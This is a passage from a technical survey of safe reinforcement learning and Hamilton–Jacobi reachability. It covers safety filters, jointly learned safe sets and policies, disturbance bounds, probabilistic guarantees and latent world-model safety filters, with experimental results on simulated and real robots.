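All of this requires Ω*, which the learner does not know at the start. Ganai and colleagues, in their survey of reachability in reinforcement learning, identify finding this set as the main difficulty. An agent can learn the set before the task, learn both at the same time, or combine them into one function.

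### Learning the set first

If V* is already available, a safety filter can enforce the rule while an ordinary algorithm learns the task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves a theorem about what the learner can eventually achieve, in answer to the common objection that the filter harms learning. It treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learner may propose any control and the filter determines which control is applied.

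Every run in this filtered environment is safe. The next state still depends only on the current state and the proposal, so standard convergence results for reinforcement learning apply. If the filter passes every control in U*(x) unchanged, every safe policy is still available and earns the same reward as without the filter. The best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, therefore earns as much as the best safe policy. The paper recommends training and deploying with the most permissive filter available.

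The theorem depends on that permissiveness. With a filter for the ellipse, the cart's learner would converge to a trip of at least 6.3 units, however long it trained. The theorem also concerns only the final return, not the speed of learning. On the curved boundary of the cart's Ω*, a switching filter replaces every proposal with full braking, so all proposals have the same outcome and give the learner no information about which way to change. This effect is called action aliasing, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) cites it as a drawback of filters that project actions onto a safe set.

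The same paper objects that switching filters produce jittery control when the task policy keeps trying to leave the set. This is true of a policy trained without the filter, but one trained with it can learn to avoid the jitter, though only if jitter lowers its reward. A designer can subtract a penalty for abrupt changes in control from the reward and add the previous control to the state, and the theorem still applies. Without such a penalty, the reward doesn't favour smooth control, and the policy may come to rely on the filter, like the quadrotor policy that crossed its height limit in every episode once the filter was off.

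### Learning the set and the task together

In 2022 and 2023, several groups trained the safety value and the task policy at the same time. They used Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on the constraints. The policy maximises reward plus the weight times the safety value. The weight grows while the policy violates the constraint and shrinks when the policy satisfies it by a margin.

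Yu and colleagues gave every state its own weight λ(x), supplied by a neural network, because the constraint has to hold at every state and not just on average. With signs changed to match the convention here, each round of their algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the current policy π and store the transitions.
2. Update the reward critic Q_r.
3. Update the safety critic Q, using the discounted safety equation for the policy π.
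4. Change π to increase Q_r(x, π(x)) + λ(x) Q(x, π(x)).
5. Raise λ(x) where Q(x, π(x)) is negative, and lower it where Q is positive.

At a state from which no policy can remain safe, Q stays negative and λ(x) rises to a preset maximum. The reward then has little effect there, and the policy mainly reduces the violation. The algorithm therefore maximises reward inside the set and reduces violations outside it, without knowing the boundary in advance.

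Yu and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy if there are finitely many states and controls, some policy satisfies all the constraints, and the functions are smooth in their parameters. The proof also requires the critics to learn much faster than the policy, and the policy much faster than the weights. They acknowledged that practical versions that use neural networks depart from these conditions.

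*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tested its method without an adversarial disturbance. For a cart-like system, the plotted learned set closely matched a grid solution. In another experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted height band. Over five runs, the method learned to follow the circle without leaving the band. A baseline with a hand-written barrier function was also safe, but it only flew horizontally because it treated every state with vertical speed as unsafe. Two baselines that used a total cost or a fixed penalty tracked the circle more closely but left the band.

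### Adding the adversary

The two 2023 papers by Li and colleagues brought disturbances into this scheme. The method in the paper on adversarial disturbances is called SAC-RIS, for "soft actor-critic with robust invariant set", after the standard algorithm it extends. It keeps the critic, safety policy and adversary described in the section on learning V*, and adds a task policy with its own reward critic. The task policy must choose controls with

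Q(x, u, μ(x)) ≥ 0,

where μ is the learned adversary. The critic measures how safe the system is if the *safety* policy takes over after u. In the method of Yu and colleagues, it measures how safe the system is if the task policy continues. A separate safety policy can certify more states, because the task policy need not be good at emergencies.

However, SAC-RIS multiplies the average of Q over a batch of states by a single weight λ, which brings back the averaging that the safety value was meant to avoid. If Q is 0.5 at nine states and −1 at the tenth, the average is 0.35 and λ shrinks, even though the control at the tenth state is unsafe.

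Li and colleagues tested SAC-RIS on two tasks with five random seeds each. In one, a cart had to reach a target quickly while keeping a pole within 0.2 radians of upright. The other was the quadrotor task with the height band. In both, the disturbance could be half as strong as the control. Against the adversary that SAC-RIS had learned, its policies ended training with zero violations and high returns. The two baselines, an ordinary constrained method and the method of Yu and colleagues, violated the limits substantially. With no disturbance, SAC-RIS again had zero violations, and its returns were about the same as the baselines'.

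SAC-RIS scored zero against only one adversary, which it had trained with. That adversary had learned to defeat the safety policy, but the test used the task policy, which may have different weaknesses. A new adversary trained against the finished task policy would have been a harder test.

The dually robust actor-critic, from the other paper, gives every state its own weight again and adds a second adversary that attacks the reward. It approximates an exact algorithm for finite systems, which repeats three steps:

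1. Improve the safety policy a few times by policy iteration, which enlarges its robust invariant set.
2. Compute the task policy's reward under the worst disturbance.
3. Inside the current set, improve the task policy using only controls that the safety critic accepts. Outside the set, copy the safety policy.

Since the set never shrinks, the task policy gets more freedom in each round, and both policies converge to optimal ones. The task policy is also safe throughout the current set at every stage. The neural network version loses this property because it replaces the exact worst case with two learned adversaries.

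Li and colleagues compared the dually robust method with five others on the cart with the pole, a racing car with seven state variables, and a two-legged walker with 17. They tested each policy without a disturbance, against an attack on safety, and against an attack on reward. As before, both attackers came from the tested method's own training. Only SAC-RIS and the dually robust method stayed safe in all three cases. SAC-RIS had never trained against attacks on reward, but a robust invariant set covers every disturbance within the bound, whatever its purpose. The dually robust method earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS. It also earned more than the two non-robust safe methods, even without a disturbance.

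### Probabilities in place of a worst case

In their 2023 paper, Ganai and colleagues took a different view of uncertainty. When the next state is random, almost every state may carry some risk of a violation, and a yes-or-no set can then be too strict to be useful. They trained a network p(x) to estimate the probability that the safest policy ever violates the constraint from x. The task policy maximises

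(1 − p)(reward value − λ · cost value) − p · cost value,

where the cost value is the discounted sum of violations. Where p is near 0, this is reward learning with a constraint. Where p is near 1, only the violations count.

They also argued that the safety value V^π is a weak training signal. If the policy improves at some moments but not at the worst one, V^π stays the same at every state before the worst moment, whereas a sum of violations changes with every improvement.

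Like other discounted values, the estimate of p understates the risk of distant failures. Its update is p(x) = max{1 if x is a violation and 0 otherwise, γ p(x')}, so a state from which failure is certain in n steps gets p = γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, a certain failure 69 steps away gets a p of about one half.

In simulated navigation, drone and locomotion tasks with up to 76 observed variables, Ganai and colleagues' method usually earned the most reward among the safe methods. On one task with buttons and moving obstacles, the method of Yu and colleagues earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. Ganai and colleagues also tested whether their method needs both the sum of violations and p. When they replaced the sum with V^π, violations became very frequent. When they kept the sum but removed p, the policy was so cautious that it earned almost no reward.

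### One value function for both

The October 2026 paper does away with the Lagrange multipliers. It learns one joint value Q_J, in which the safety value caps the reward. Written for a deterministic system, the equation is

Q_J(x, u, d) = (1 − γ) min{ r, K h(x) } + γ min{ r + max over u' of min over d' of Q_J(x', u', d'), K Q^π(x, u, d) }.

Here π is the policy that picks the best control according to Q_J, Q^π is its discounted safety value, and K is a large constant. The rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R.

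If K is so large that K h and K Q^π exceed any possible return wherever the policy is safe, the reward term is the smaller one in both minima, and the equation becomes the ordinary one, Q_J = r + γ max min Q_J. After an unsafe control, Q^π is negative for some disturbance, so the cap lowers Q_J far below zero. A policy that maximises Q_J therefore avoids unsafe controls and, among the safe ones, chooses the one with the highest return.

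The difficulty is that the cap depends on the policy, which depends on Q_J, which depends on the cap. With either Q^π or the policy held fixed, the update of the other is a contraction. But a tiny change in Q_J can switch the best control, and Q^π then jumps. The paper's convergence argument handles this in three steps:

1. The safety critic learns much faster than Q_J, so it has almost caught up with the current policy at any time. Where two controls tie, the argument follows all the policies that the tie allows and averages over them.
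2. Call the joint values *safe* if every safe control has a value of at least zero and every unsafe one a clearly negative value for some disturbance. Once Q_J is close enough to a safe configuration, its distance from the safe configurations shrinks exponentially.
3. If K is large enough, Q_J then converges to the highest return that any safe policy can guarantee.

The proof covers finite systems and starts from values already close to a safe configuration. It does not show that training from random values gets that close.

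It also assumes that the safety critic gives every unsafe control a negative value, but discounting can make some of these values positive. On the cart with γ = 0.99, an unsafe control at speed 1 near the curved boundary leads to a violation almost 400 steps later. With full braking, the discounted safety value there is still about 0.6, so the assumption fails.

The required K can be enormous. The bound is

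K ≥ (2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)δ),

where δ is the smallest safety value that any safe policy has in Ω*. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, K must be at least 10,100. If h is exactly zero at some state in Ω*, as for the cart at rest at the end of the track, then δ = 0 and no finite K is enough. For this case the paper offers a second theorem, in which the lost reward vanishes as K grows. But that theorem assumes a policy with a positive safety value everywhere in Ω*, and no policy can have one at a state where h is zero. In practice, the paper recommends making K as large as training tolerates, since large values cause numerical instability.

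JointSAC, the version with neural networks, also trains an adversary. The experiments covered 11 simulated walking, running and balancing tasks under adversarial disturbances, with five training seeds and 300 test runs per seed. For five of the tasks, the table gives the average return and, after the slash, the average cost per run.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO with multiplier | SAC with multiplier |
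|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 999 / 0.00 | 1,000 / 0.00 | 506 / 0.60 | 1,000 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| Walker with speed limit | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 1,583 / 1.56 | 462 / 0.76 |

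PPO and SAC are standard algorithms, used here with a Lagrange multiplier on the total cost. JointSAC had a higher return than the safety filter on 10 of the 11 tasks, often two or three times as high. The two were similarly safe. Each had an average cost of 0.00 on seven tasks, though the filter's worst average was 0.35 and JointSAC's was 0.03. The theorem about filters assumes an exact and fully permissive filter, so the gap in return does not contradict it, but the gap shows how much reward a learned filter can lose in practice.

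### When the safe actions are not connected

For the cart, the safe controls at any state form an interval. A drone flying toward an obstacle may be able to pass it on the left or right but not fly straight ahead, so its safe controls form two separate groups. Most of the policies above output a single control or a bell-shaped distribution around one. If such a distribution covers both groups, it also puts probability on the controls between them, which lead to a collision.

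*Safe Score Matching* (2026) therefore uses a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a control through several small correction steps and can represent separate groups of controls. At states the safety critic classifies as safe, the corrections push safe controls towards higher reward, and at states it classifies as unsafe, they push controls towards a smaller worst violation. In one test, a drone that started from nearly the same place each time sometimes passed the obstacles on the left and sometimes on the right.

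The method had the best main task score on two quadrotor tasks and on a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables. On the task with a narrow height band, it classified the fewest states as safe, and a larger share of the states accepted by the 2023 method of Ganai and colleagues were in fact safe. The older methods were also retested on a running task with a speed limit, using five seeds. The diffusion policy had a reward of 2,754 and a cost of 0.0, while the method of Ganai and colleagues had a reward of 2,323 and a cost of 8.4. The method of Yu and colleagues had an average reward of 5,014 but a cost of 392, because two of its five seeds broke the limit at almost every step. The model had no disturbance, so the set is the viability kernel and not the robust one.

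### V* at the end of a plan

A controller with a model can also plan instead of learning a task policy. Model predictive control plans a few steps ahead, applies the first control and plans again. A plan may respect the limits at every step and still end in a state from which failure is unavoidable. To prevent this, *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds the constraint that V* ≥ 0 at the last planned state.

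With an exact V* and no disturbance, the planner can always find a valid plan. After applying the first control, it can keep the rest of the old plan, which ends in Ω*, and append one control that keeps the state there. This works for any planning length.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with 14 state variables and weakened motors. The arm had to move a heavy load around an obstacle. They learned V* with a variant of DeepReach and ran each method from 100 random starts. The table shows the percentage of runs without a collision.

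| Steps planned ahead | Plain planner | Planner with V* at the end | Plain planner with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 70 | 81 | 83 |
| 10 | 81 | 84 | 88 |
| 12 | 83 | 84 | 90 |
| 15 | 84 | 88 | 82 |

V* helped most when the plan was short, as the theory predicts. But the constrained planner still failed in 12 to 20 percent of runs, and the filter did better at three of the five plan lengths. In 72 of the planner's 83 failures, the optimiser had stopped satisfying the condition on V* while the arm was still inside the learned safe set. The learned function changes so rapidly in places that the optimiser could not find a plan meeting the condition. Demanding a larger margin, the usual remedy for an inaccurate V*, made the optimisation even harder.

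On a real arm, the constrained planner succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, the filter in 4 and the plain planner in 3. With only 10 trials, the difference between 8 and 4 could be chance.

### Data from the wrong places

Learning the set and the task together is circular. The safety value of a state depends on what could happen from there, including after mistakes and unusual disturbances, but the training data come mostly from the task policy, which visits the states where it earns reward. In their dual-robustness paper, Li and colleagues consider learning the set completely before the task instead. This works well when the values are stored in a table, but they warn that it can perform poorly with networks because the safety critic and the task policy then learn from different data.

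Joint training reduces this mismatch, but it corrects some of the critic's errors more reliably than others. If the critic overrates the safety of a high-reward state, the task policy goes there and fails, and the data from that failure corrects the critic. When the critic underrates a safe state, the policy stays away and so collects little data that could correct the error. A critic that wrongly rejects every position beyond 1.5 on the cart's track could therefore keep doing so, and the policy would miss all the reward there. The critic can also continue to overrate the safety of states that offer no reward, which does no harm until a new task or an unexpected push takes the system there.

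A simulator can partly remedy this because it can start runs in any state. Yu and colleagues prove that if the starting states cover all of Ω*, any policy that satisfies their constraints at every safe starting state is safe on all of Ω*. They mention that starting states are commonly spread evenly over the constraint set. The dually robust method switches at random between its two adversaries during training, so its data include attacks on safety even when the task is going well, but the controls in these data still come from the task policy.

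*Safe Score Matching* shows how to allow for the remaining error. If the critic's error never exceeds ε, accepting only values at or above ε (in the sign convention used here) excludes every unsafe state and control. But ε is unknown for a network that learns from constantly changing data, and the paper's experiments used a threshold of zero.

Joint training is not safe while it runs, because it corrects the critic through failures. Yu and colleagues report that their method violates the limits more often early in training, since it explores the boundary of the safe set instead of staying well inside. Li and colleagues call SAC-RIS's violations during training "considerable" and conclude that it is unsuitable for learning directly on a real machine. Ganai and colleagues left violations during training as an open problem in 2023. On the velocity tasks, the diffusion policy's cost peaked within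 the first 100,000 steps and stayed low afterwards.

A correct filter prevents violations while the task policy learns, but it needs V*, which must first be computed or learned. A designer with a reliable model can compute V* without any failures. Otherwise, a learner has to find the set's boundary by crossing it. This is harmless in a simulator, but the result is safe to use only if the real machine has the same boundary.

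## When the disturbance bound, the model or the observation is wrong

A computed set can be wrong in two ways. First, discounting, a coarse grid or a badly trained network can make it differ from Ω*, as earlier sections discussed. Second, Ω* itself depends on the disturbance bound, model f, state x and constraint function h that the designer chose. If any of these does not fit the real machine, even an exact Ω* is the wrong set, and tests in the same simulator will not reveal the error.

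### Choosing the disturbance bound

Oh and colleagues include the disturbance bound in the operating conditions under which the guarantee is meant to hold. Suppose the cart's designer allows for pushes of up to 0.5, but real pushes reach 0.6. A cart at position 1 with speed 1 is on the boundary of the computed set, so the filter starts to brake. Against the stronger push, the cart slows at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.5, so it needs 1.25 units to stop and ends up 0.25 past the end of the track. About 11% of the states in the computed set are unsafe against the stronger push.

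A bound that is too large shrinks the set instead. With pushes of up to δ, the cart's stopping-distance formula gives these sets:

| Largest push δ | Highest safe speed | Area of Ω* | Share of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 13.33 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 12.44 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10.67 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 1.41 | 7.54 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 4.77 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.51 | 9% |
| 1 or more | – | 0 | 0% |

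From δ = 0.5 upwards, the area is proportional to the square root of the braking authority 1 − δ, so it shrinks increasingly fast as δ grows. At δ = 1 the push can cancel the motor, and a cart that has started to move may never stop. In discrete time Ω* is then empty, so a designer who doubles an estimate of 0.5 as a safety margin is left without a safe set.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* measured the same trade-off on a simulated car whose controller observes it only through images. A learned model predicts a probability distribution over the next state. The disturbance may replace this distribution with any other within a certain distance, provided the resulting states resemble the training data. The method uses held-out recordings to choose a distance that covers nearly all of their transitions. At that distance, the learned value function labelled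 6.6% of the unsafe states safe and 2.3% of the safe states unsafe. Halving the distance raised the share of unsafe states labelled safe to 27.1%, and doubling it raised the share of safe states labelled unsafe to 73.3%.

Some model errors cannot be covered by any reasonable disturbance bound. If the cart's motor responds late, it may still be pushing forwards at full force just after the controller orders full braking. Treated as a disturbance, this error is a push of 2, twice the motor's strength, and the set becomes empty. If the state x is expanded to include the commands that have not yet taken effect, the delay becomes part of f, and the cart only has to start braking slightly earlier.

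### Whether to plan for the worst case

A worst-case bound ignores how likely each sequence of pushes is. If a cart moves at speed 1 and pushes can reach 0.9, the worst case is a push of 0.9 that lasts for the entire braking time. The cart then needs 5 units to stop, which is more than the length of the track. If the push is instead random at each step, uniform between −0.9 and 0.9 and independent of earlier pushes, the pushes nearly cancel and the cart stops after 0.5 units, give or take about 0.02. For this kind of noise, the worst-case set excludes far too many states.

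Independence between steps is a strong assumption, though. A slope or a steady headwind pushes the same way at every step, and so may a model error, which d is also supposed to represent. The probability of such errors is usually unknown, but worst-case analysis doesn't require knowing it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the worst fraction β of outcomes, so β = 1 gives the ordinary average and β near zero approaches the worst case.

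The study of latent disturbances compared these standards on a simulated robot arm that had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied at random between runs, and the arm could not observe them. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, followed after the slash by the percentage that failed. The rest ran out of time.

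| Safety filter plans for | Task policy from reinforcement learning | Task policy from imitation |
|---|---|---|
| (no filter) | 44 / 54 | 55 / 42 |
| the average outcome | 45 / 54 | 56 / 40 |
| the worst 10% (CVaR) | 39 / 48 | 13 / 19 |
| the worst plausible outcome | 73 / 19 | 63 / 24 |
| the worst outcome, plausible or not | 0 / 43 | 0 / 11 |

Planning for the worst plausible outcome worked much better than planning for the average, even though the physical properties were random rather than adversarial. This is probably because friction stays the same throughout a run, so an unlucky value does not average out. In the last row, the disturbance could produce states unlike any in the training data, and the arm never completed the task. Planning for the worst case worked here only because the method restricted the disturbances to realistic ones.

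### Noise without a bound

Many noise models, including the normal distribution, give arbitrarily large pushes a positive probability. If such noise adds to the cart's acceleration, the next state can lie outside any given bounded set, whatever the controller does. No bounded set except the empty one is then robust invariant. (There are exceptions for other kinds of noise. If the noise is proportional to the state, for example, it vanishes at zero, and the set {0} can still be invariant.)

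Small risks add up over time. If the chance of failure is one in a million at every step, the chance of surviving a million steps is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

The cart takes 200 steps per unit of time, so a million steps take 83 minutes if the unit is a second. Failure is almost certain over a long enough run, so a useful guarantee needs to include a probability and usually a time limit.

The most direct replacement for V* is the highest probability of respecting the limits for N steps. Let p₀(x) be 1 for permitted states and 0 for forbidden ones, and let

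p_{n+1}(x) = max over u of E[ p_n(f(x, u, d)) ] for permitted x, and 0 otherwise.

The set of states with p_N(x) ≥ 1 − ε then replaces K_N. This is the recursion for Ω* with an expectation instead of a worst case.

A second definition still uses an invariant set, but requires only that from every state in S, some control keeps the next state in S with probability at least 1 − ε. The system then stays in S for N steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^N. For this bound to guarantee a 99% probability of staying in S over a million steps, ε can be at most about 10⁻⁸.

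Some definitions only require the state to be in S with probability 1 − ε at each time separately, which is much weaker than requiring it to stay in S for a whole run with that probability. If d in the earlier example e' = 0.5e + d, with the limit |e| ≤ 2, instead follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, then in the long run the limit holds at any given step with probability 99.95%. But more than 99% of runs with 10,000 steps violate it at least once.

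Barrier functions also have a probabilistic version. Let B be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 at every forbidden state, and suppose some control keeps the expected value of B from rising by more than c per step. Under that control, the chance of failure within N steps of starting from x is at most B(x) + cN. If each run is stopped at its first failure or after N steps, whichever comes first, the expected value of B at that point is at most B(x) + cN. This expected value is also at least the probability of failure, because B is at least 1 at every failure and non-negative elsewhere.

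A designer can also keep the robust set and choose a bound that the noise rarely exceeds. If the cart's pushes have a standard deviation of 0.1, a bound of 0.5 is five standard deviations, and a push exceeds it about once in 1.7 million steps. No push exceeds the bound in 56% of million-step runs, so the guarantee holds in at least 56% of them. The true share is probably far higher, because a push of 0.6 that lasts one step changes the speed by only 0.0005 more than a push of 0.5 would.

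### Learning the bound from data

A robot can measure the disturbance rather than guess it, by comparing the state after each step with the model's prediction. A Gaussian process fitted to these differences gives an estimate m(x) of the disturbance at every state, with a standard deviation σ(x) that is small near the data and large far from it. The bound becomes m(x) ± zσ(x), where a larger z makes the bound more cautious. In 2018, Fisac and co-authors combined a model of this kind with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and updated the safe set as data arrived.

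Suppose the cart has m = 0 and σ = 0.25 before any measurement. With z = 2, the bound is 0.5 and the area of Ω* is 10.67. Later, the data give m = 0.1 and σ = 0.05 everywhere, so the push is always between 0 and 0.2 to the right. The cart can now brake at a rate of at least 0.8 when moving right and 1 when moving left, and the area grows to 13.0.

However, the Gaussian process requires assumptions, before any data arrive, about the typical size of the disturbance and how quickly it can change from one state to another. If a car has only driven on a dry road, the model's predictions may be wrong at the edge of a patch of ice even though its estimated uncertainty is low. The robot also needs an initial safe set in which to collect data.

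In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai object that recomputing the set is too slow for systems with many variables, and that the Gaussian-process approach assumes a disturbance that does not depend on the control. They instead consider unknown physical parameters p, such as the mass of a robot's links. Before deployment, they train one safety policy π(x, p) on many values of p. The robot then simulates this policy from its current state for several values of p in the range it still considers possible. If the lowest h in these simulations is high enough, the robot may take any action; otherwise, it follows the safety policy. The robot uses each new transition to update the range. The method worked in simulation on a quadrotor with eight state variables and an arm with six. It assumes that the true parameters lie in the initial range and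 account for most of the model's error.

*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) handles unknown parameters and bounded disturbances together. It adapts the safe set online to the remaining parameter error, and its guarantee holds only if the system starts inside the initial adapted set. *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (2025) estimates the disturbance while the system runs and subtracts the estimate from the control. The method needs no bound on the disturbance's size, but the disturbance must satisfy another condition, and the remaining error is larger when the disturbance changes faster. Subtracting the estimate also can't help the cart against a push stronger than its motor.

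### Safety values computed from images

So far, the controller has had access to the state x. A robot arm that serves a fried egg has camera images instead, and nobody can easily list the variables that describe the egg, the oil and the spatula. A world model learns a substitute for the state from recordings. One network, the encoder, turns images into a list of numbers z, the latent state. A second network predicts the next z from the current z and the control.

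*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise failures from z, and uses it in place of h. The paper then learns the safety value function entirely on trajectories that the world model generates. The latent state in its experiments had 544 entries. The latent safety filter works like any other switching filter, with z in place of x.

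*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a certificate for the latent state does not automatically certify the real system. Even a perfect V* for the world model only means that the *predicted* z can avoid the *predicted* failures. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the estimates become too optimistic in situations unlike the training data. Its remedy is to train several prediction networks and treat any latent state on which they disagree as a failure.

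The calibrated worst-case method from the block experiment addresses the same problem with an adversary that acts on the latent state. It was also tested on a real arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, with the spatula either bare or covered with one of two kinds of tape to change the friction. The robust filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. However, the adversary can only find outcomes that the world model has learned to represent, so the recordings have to include failures and unusual conditions.

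### When the world model is confidently wrong

Disagreement between networks does not reveal an error that they all share. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' predictions matched throughout but were all wrong, and the car hit an obstacle. Another filter, which compares the safety critic's output with its training target, also failed because the critic and the target were both based on the same wrong model.

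Cao and Bansal's filter uses the observed prediction error instead. At every step it does the following:

1. Measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new image.
2. Set a radius from the errors so far. The radius tends to grow after an error larger than the current radius and to shrink otherwise, and it never exceeds a cap calibrated on earlier recordings.
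3. Find the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted state, and switch to the fallback policy if it is too low.

One study compared four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images reached the world model late, the study's own filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter.

The theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the bound is weak with the settings used on the real arm. With probability at least 75%, the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. In a run of 100 steps, this allows up to 62 such steps. The theorem also does not bound how often failures occur.

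Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive. It helps when the error appears while there is still time to respond, as in the slippery zone. Worn brakes on a cart are harder to handle, because the model predicts the cart's motion correctly until the filter brakes at the boundary of the set, when it is too late to stop safely.

### Hazards that the sensors do not show

The definition of Ω* assumes that the controller can tell states apart. In the earlier system x' = x + u, with u either −1 or +1, let the permitted states be 0 and 1. Both are safe, since the controller can alternate between them by choosing +1 from 0 and −1 from 1. But if the sensor gives the same reading in both states and the controller doesn't know where it started, either choice may take the system out of the permitted set. To guarantee safety, a controller with incomplete observations must choose a control that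 is safe for every state it could be in.

A learned latent state may also fail to represent the hidden variable at all. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with an arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with only a colour camera, but lifted it every time with both colour and infrared cameras.

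Accuracy alone would have understated the problem with the colour images. A classifier that used only colour images was right 87% of the time, against 97% for infrared. Kim and colleagues therefore also estimated how much of the uncertainty about the safety label each kind of image removes, which was 22% for colour and 80% for infrared.

They then trained a world model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and often earlier than necessary. The filter had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still could not determine from colour images when to lift it.

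In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. The camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused a spill. Kim and colleagues therefore recalibrated the filter to block any sequence with a predicted probability of 2% or more. This reduced spills from full bottles to 14% of trials, the same as for a model with a touch sensor and its own calibrated threshold. But the camera-only filter also blocked 82% of the harmless pours from empty bottles, compared with 40% for the filter with touch.

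### One filter for many rules or many robots

Most latent filters enforce one fixed constraint on one robot. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter that takes the constraint as text, such as "avoid the milk box". In a simulated task where an arm moved a block past other objects, the filter reduced collisions with forbidden objects from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. A version given exact object positions also collided in 46% of runs, so poor vision was not the main problem in that task. But in a table-wiping task, exact positions reduced collisions from 72% to 48%.

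The filter partly identified which object the text referred to. In the block task, when the task policy steered towards one object at a time, the arm touched permitted objects in 74% of runs and forbidden ones in 26%. With objects new to the filter, the figures were 60% and 52%, so it hardly distinguished permitted objects from forbidden ones.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, used one safety filter for several robots. The same hand movement can be safe for one arm but make another arm's elbow hit an obstacle, so their networks receive the position and motion of every link. They trained on four two-armed robots in simulation and tested on a fifth, leaving out each of the five in turn. Collisions fell from 64.1% of runs to 39.8% on the training robots and 49.8% on the new ones, but on one new robot they rose from 51.6% to 56.0%.

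The obstacle in these tests never moved, so an exact filter would have prevented every collision from a safe start. The discount factor of 0.9, at 25 steps per second, may explain part of the gap. On the doomed chain from the section on discounting, a filter with this factor accepts states as close as 0.28 seconds to failure. But arms that can stop almost at once don't need to brake as early as the cart, so the discount factor may matter less for them.

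### Constraints that are hard to write down

A formula for h is easy to write when the constraint is a distance to an obstacle, but much harder when the constraint is to avoid spilling, toppling a stack or leaving a container unstable. In such cases, h usually comes from labelled examples. For the fried egg, people recorded 900 runs by remote control and marked the frames that showed a failure.

A small error in these labels can cause a large error in Ω*. If the learned h misses an obstacle on the cart's track, the filter lets the cart drive into it. False alarms shrink Ω*. If the classifier wrongly marks a strip 0.02 wide in the middle of the track as forbidden, which is half a percent of the track, the cart has to be able to stop before the strip from either side, so the track becomes two short ones. With pushes of up to 0.5, the area of Ω* then falls by about 30%, from 10.67 to about 7.5.

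Designers can add the labels at different stages. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares a classifier on top of a finished world model, a world model also trained to predict the labels, and a separate encoder trained on the labels alone. A classifier added afterwards cannot recover information that the latent state has lost. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change the constraint while the robot is running. It treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to an example of what the robot should avoid exceeds a calibrated threshold.

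Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could replace the human labellers. For their work on language-conditioned filters, Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of them on 250 images with a failure and 250 without. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the harmless images but only 56.4% of the failures. Five of the eleven caught fewer than 10% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most, 85.6%, but raised a false alarm on 64.4% of the harmless images. Tabbara and colleagues therefore calculated h from their simulator's exact object positions, which a robot in a real kitchen does not have.
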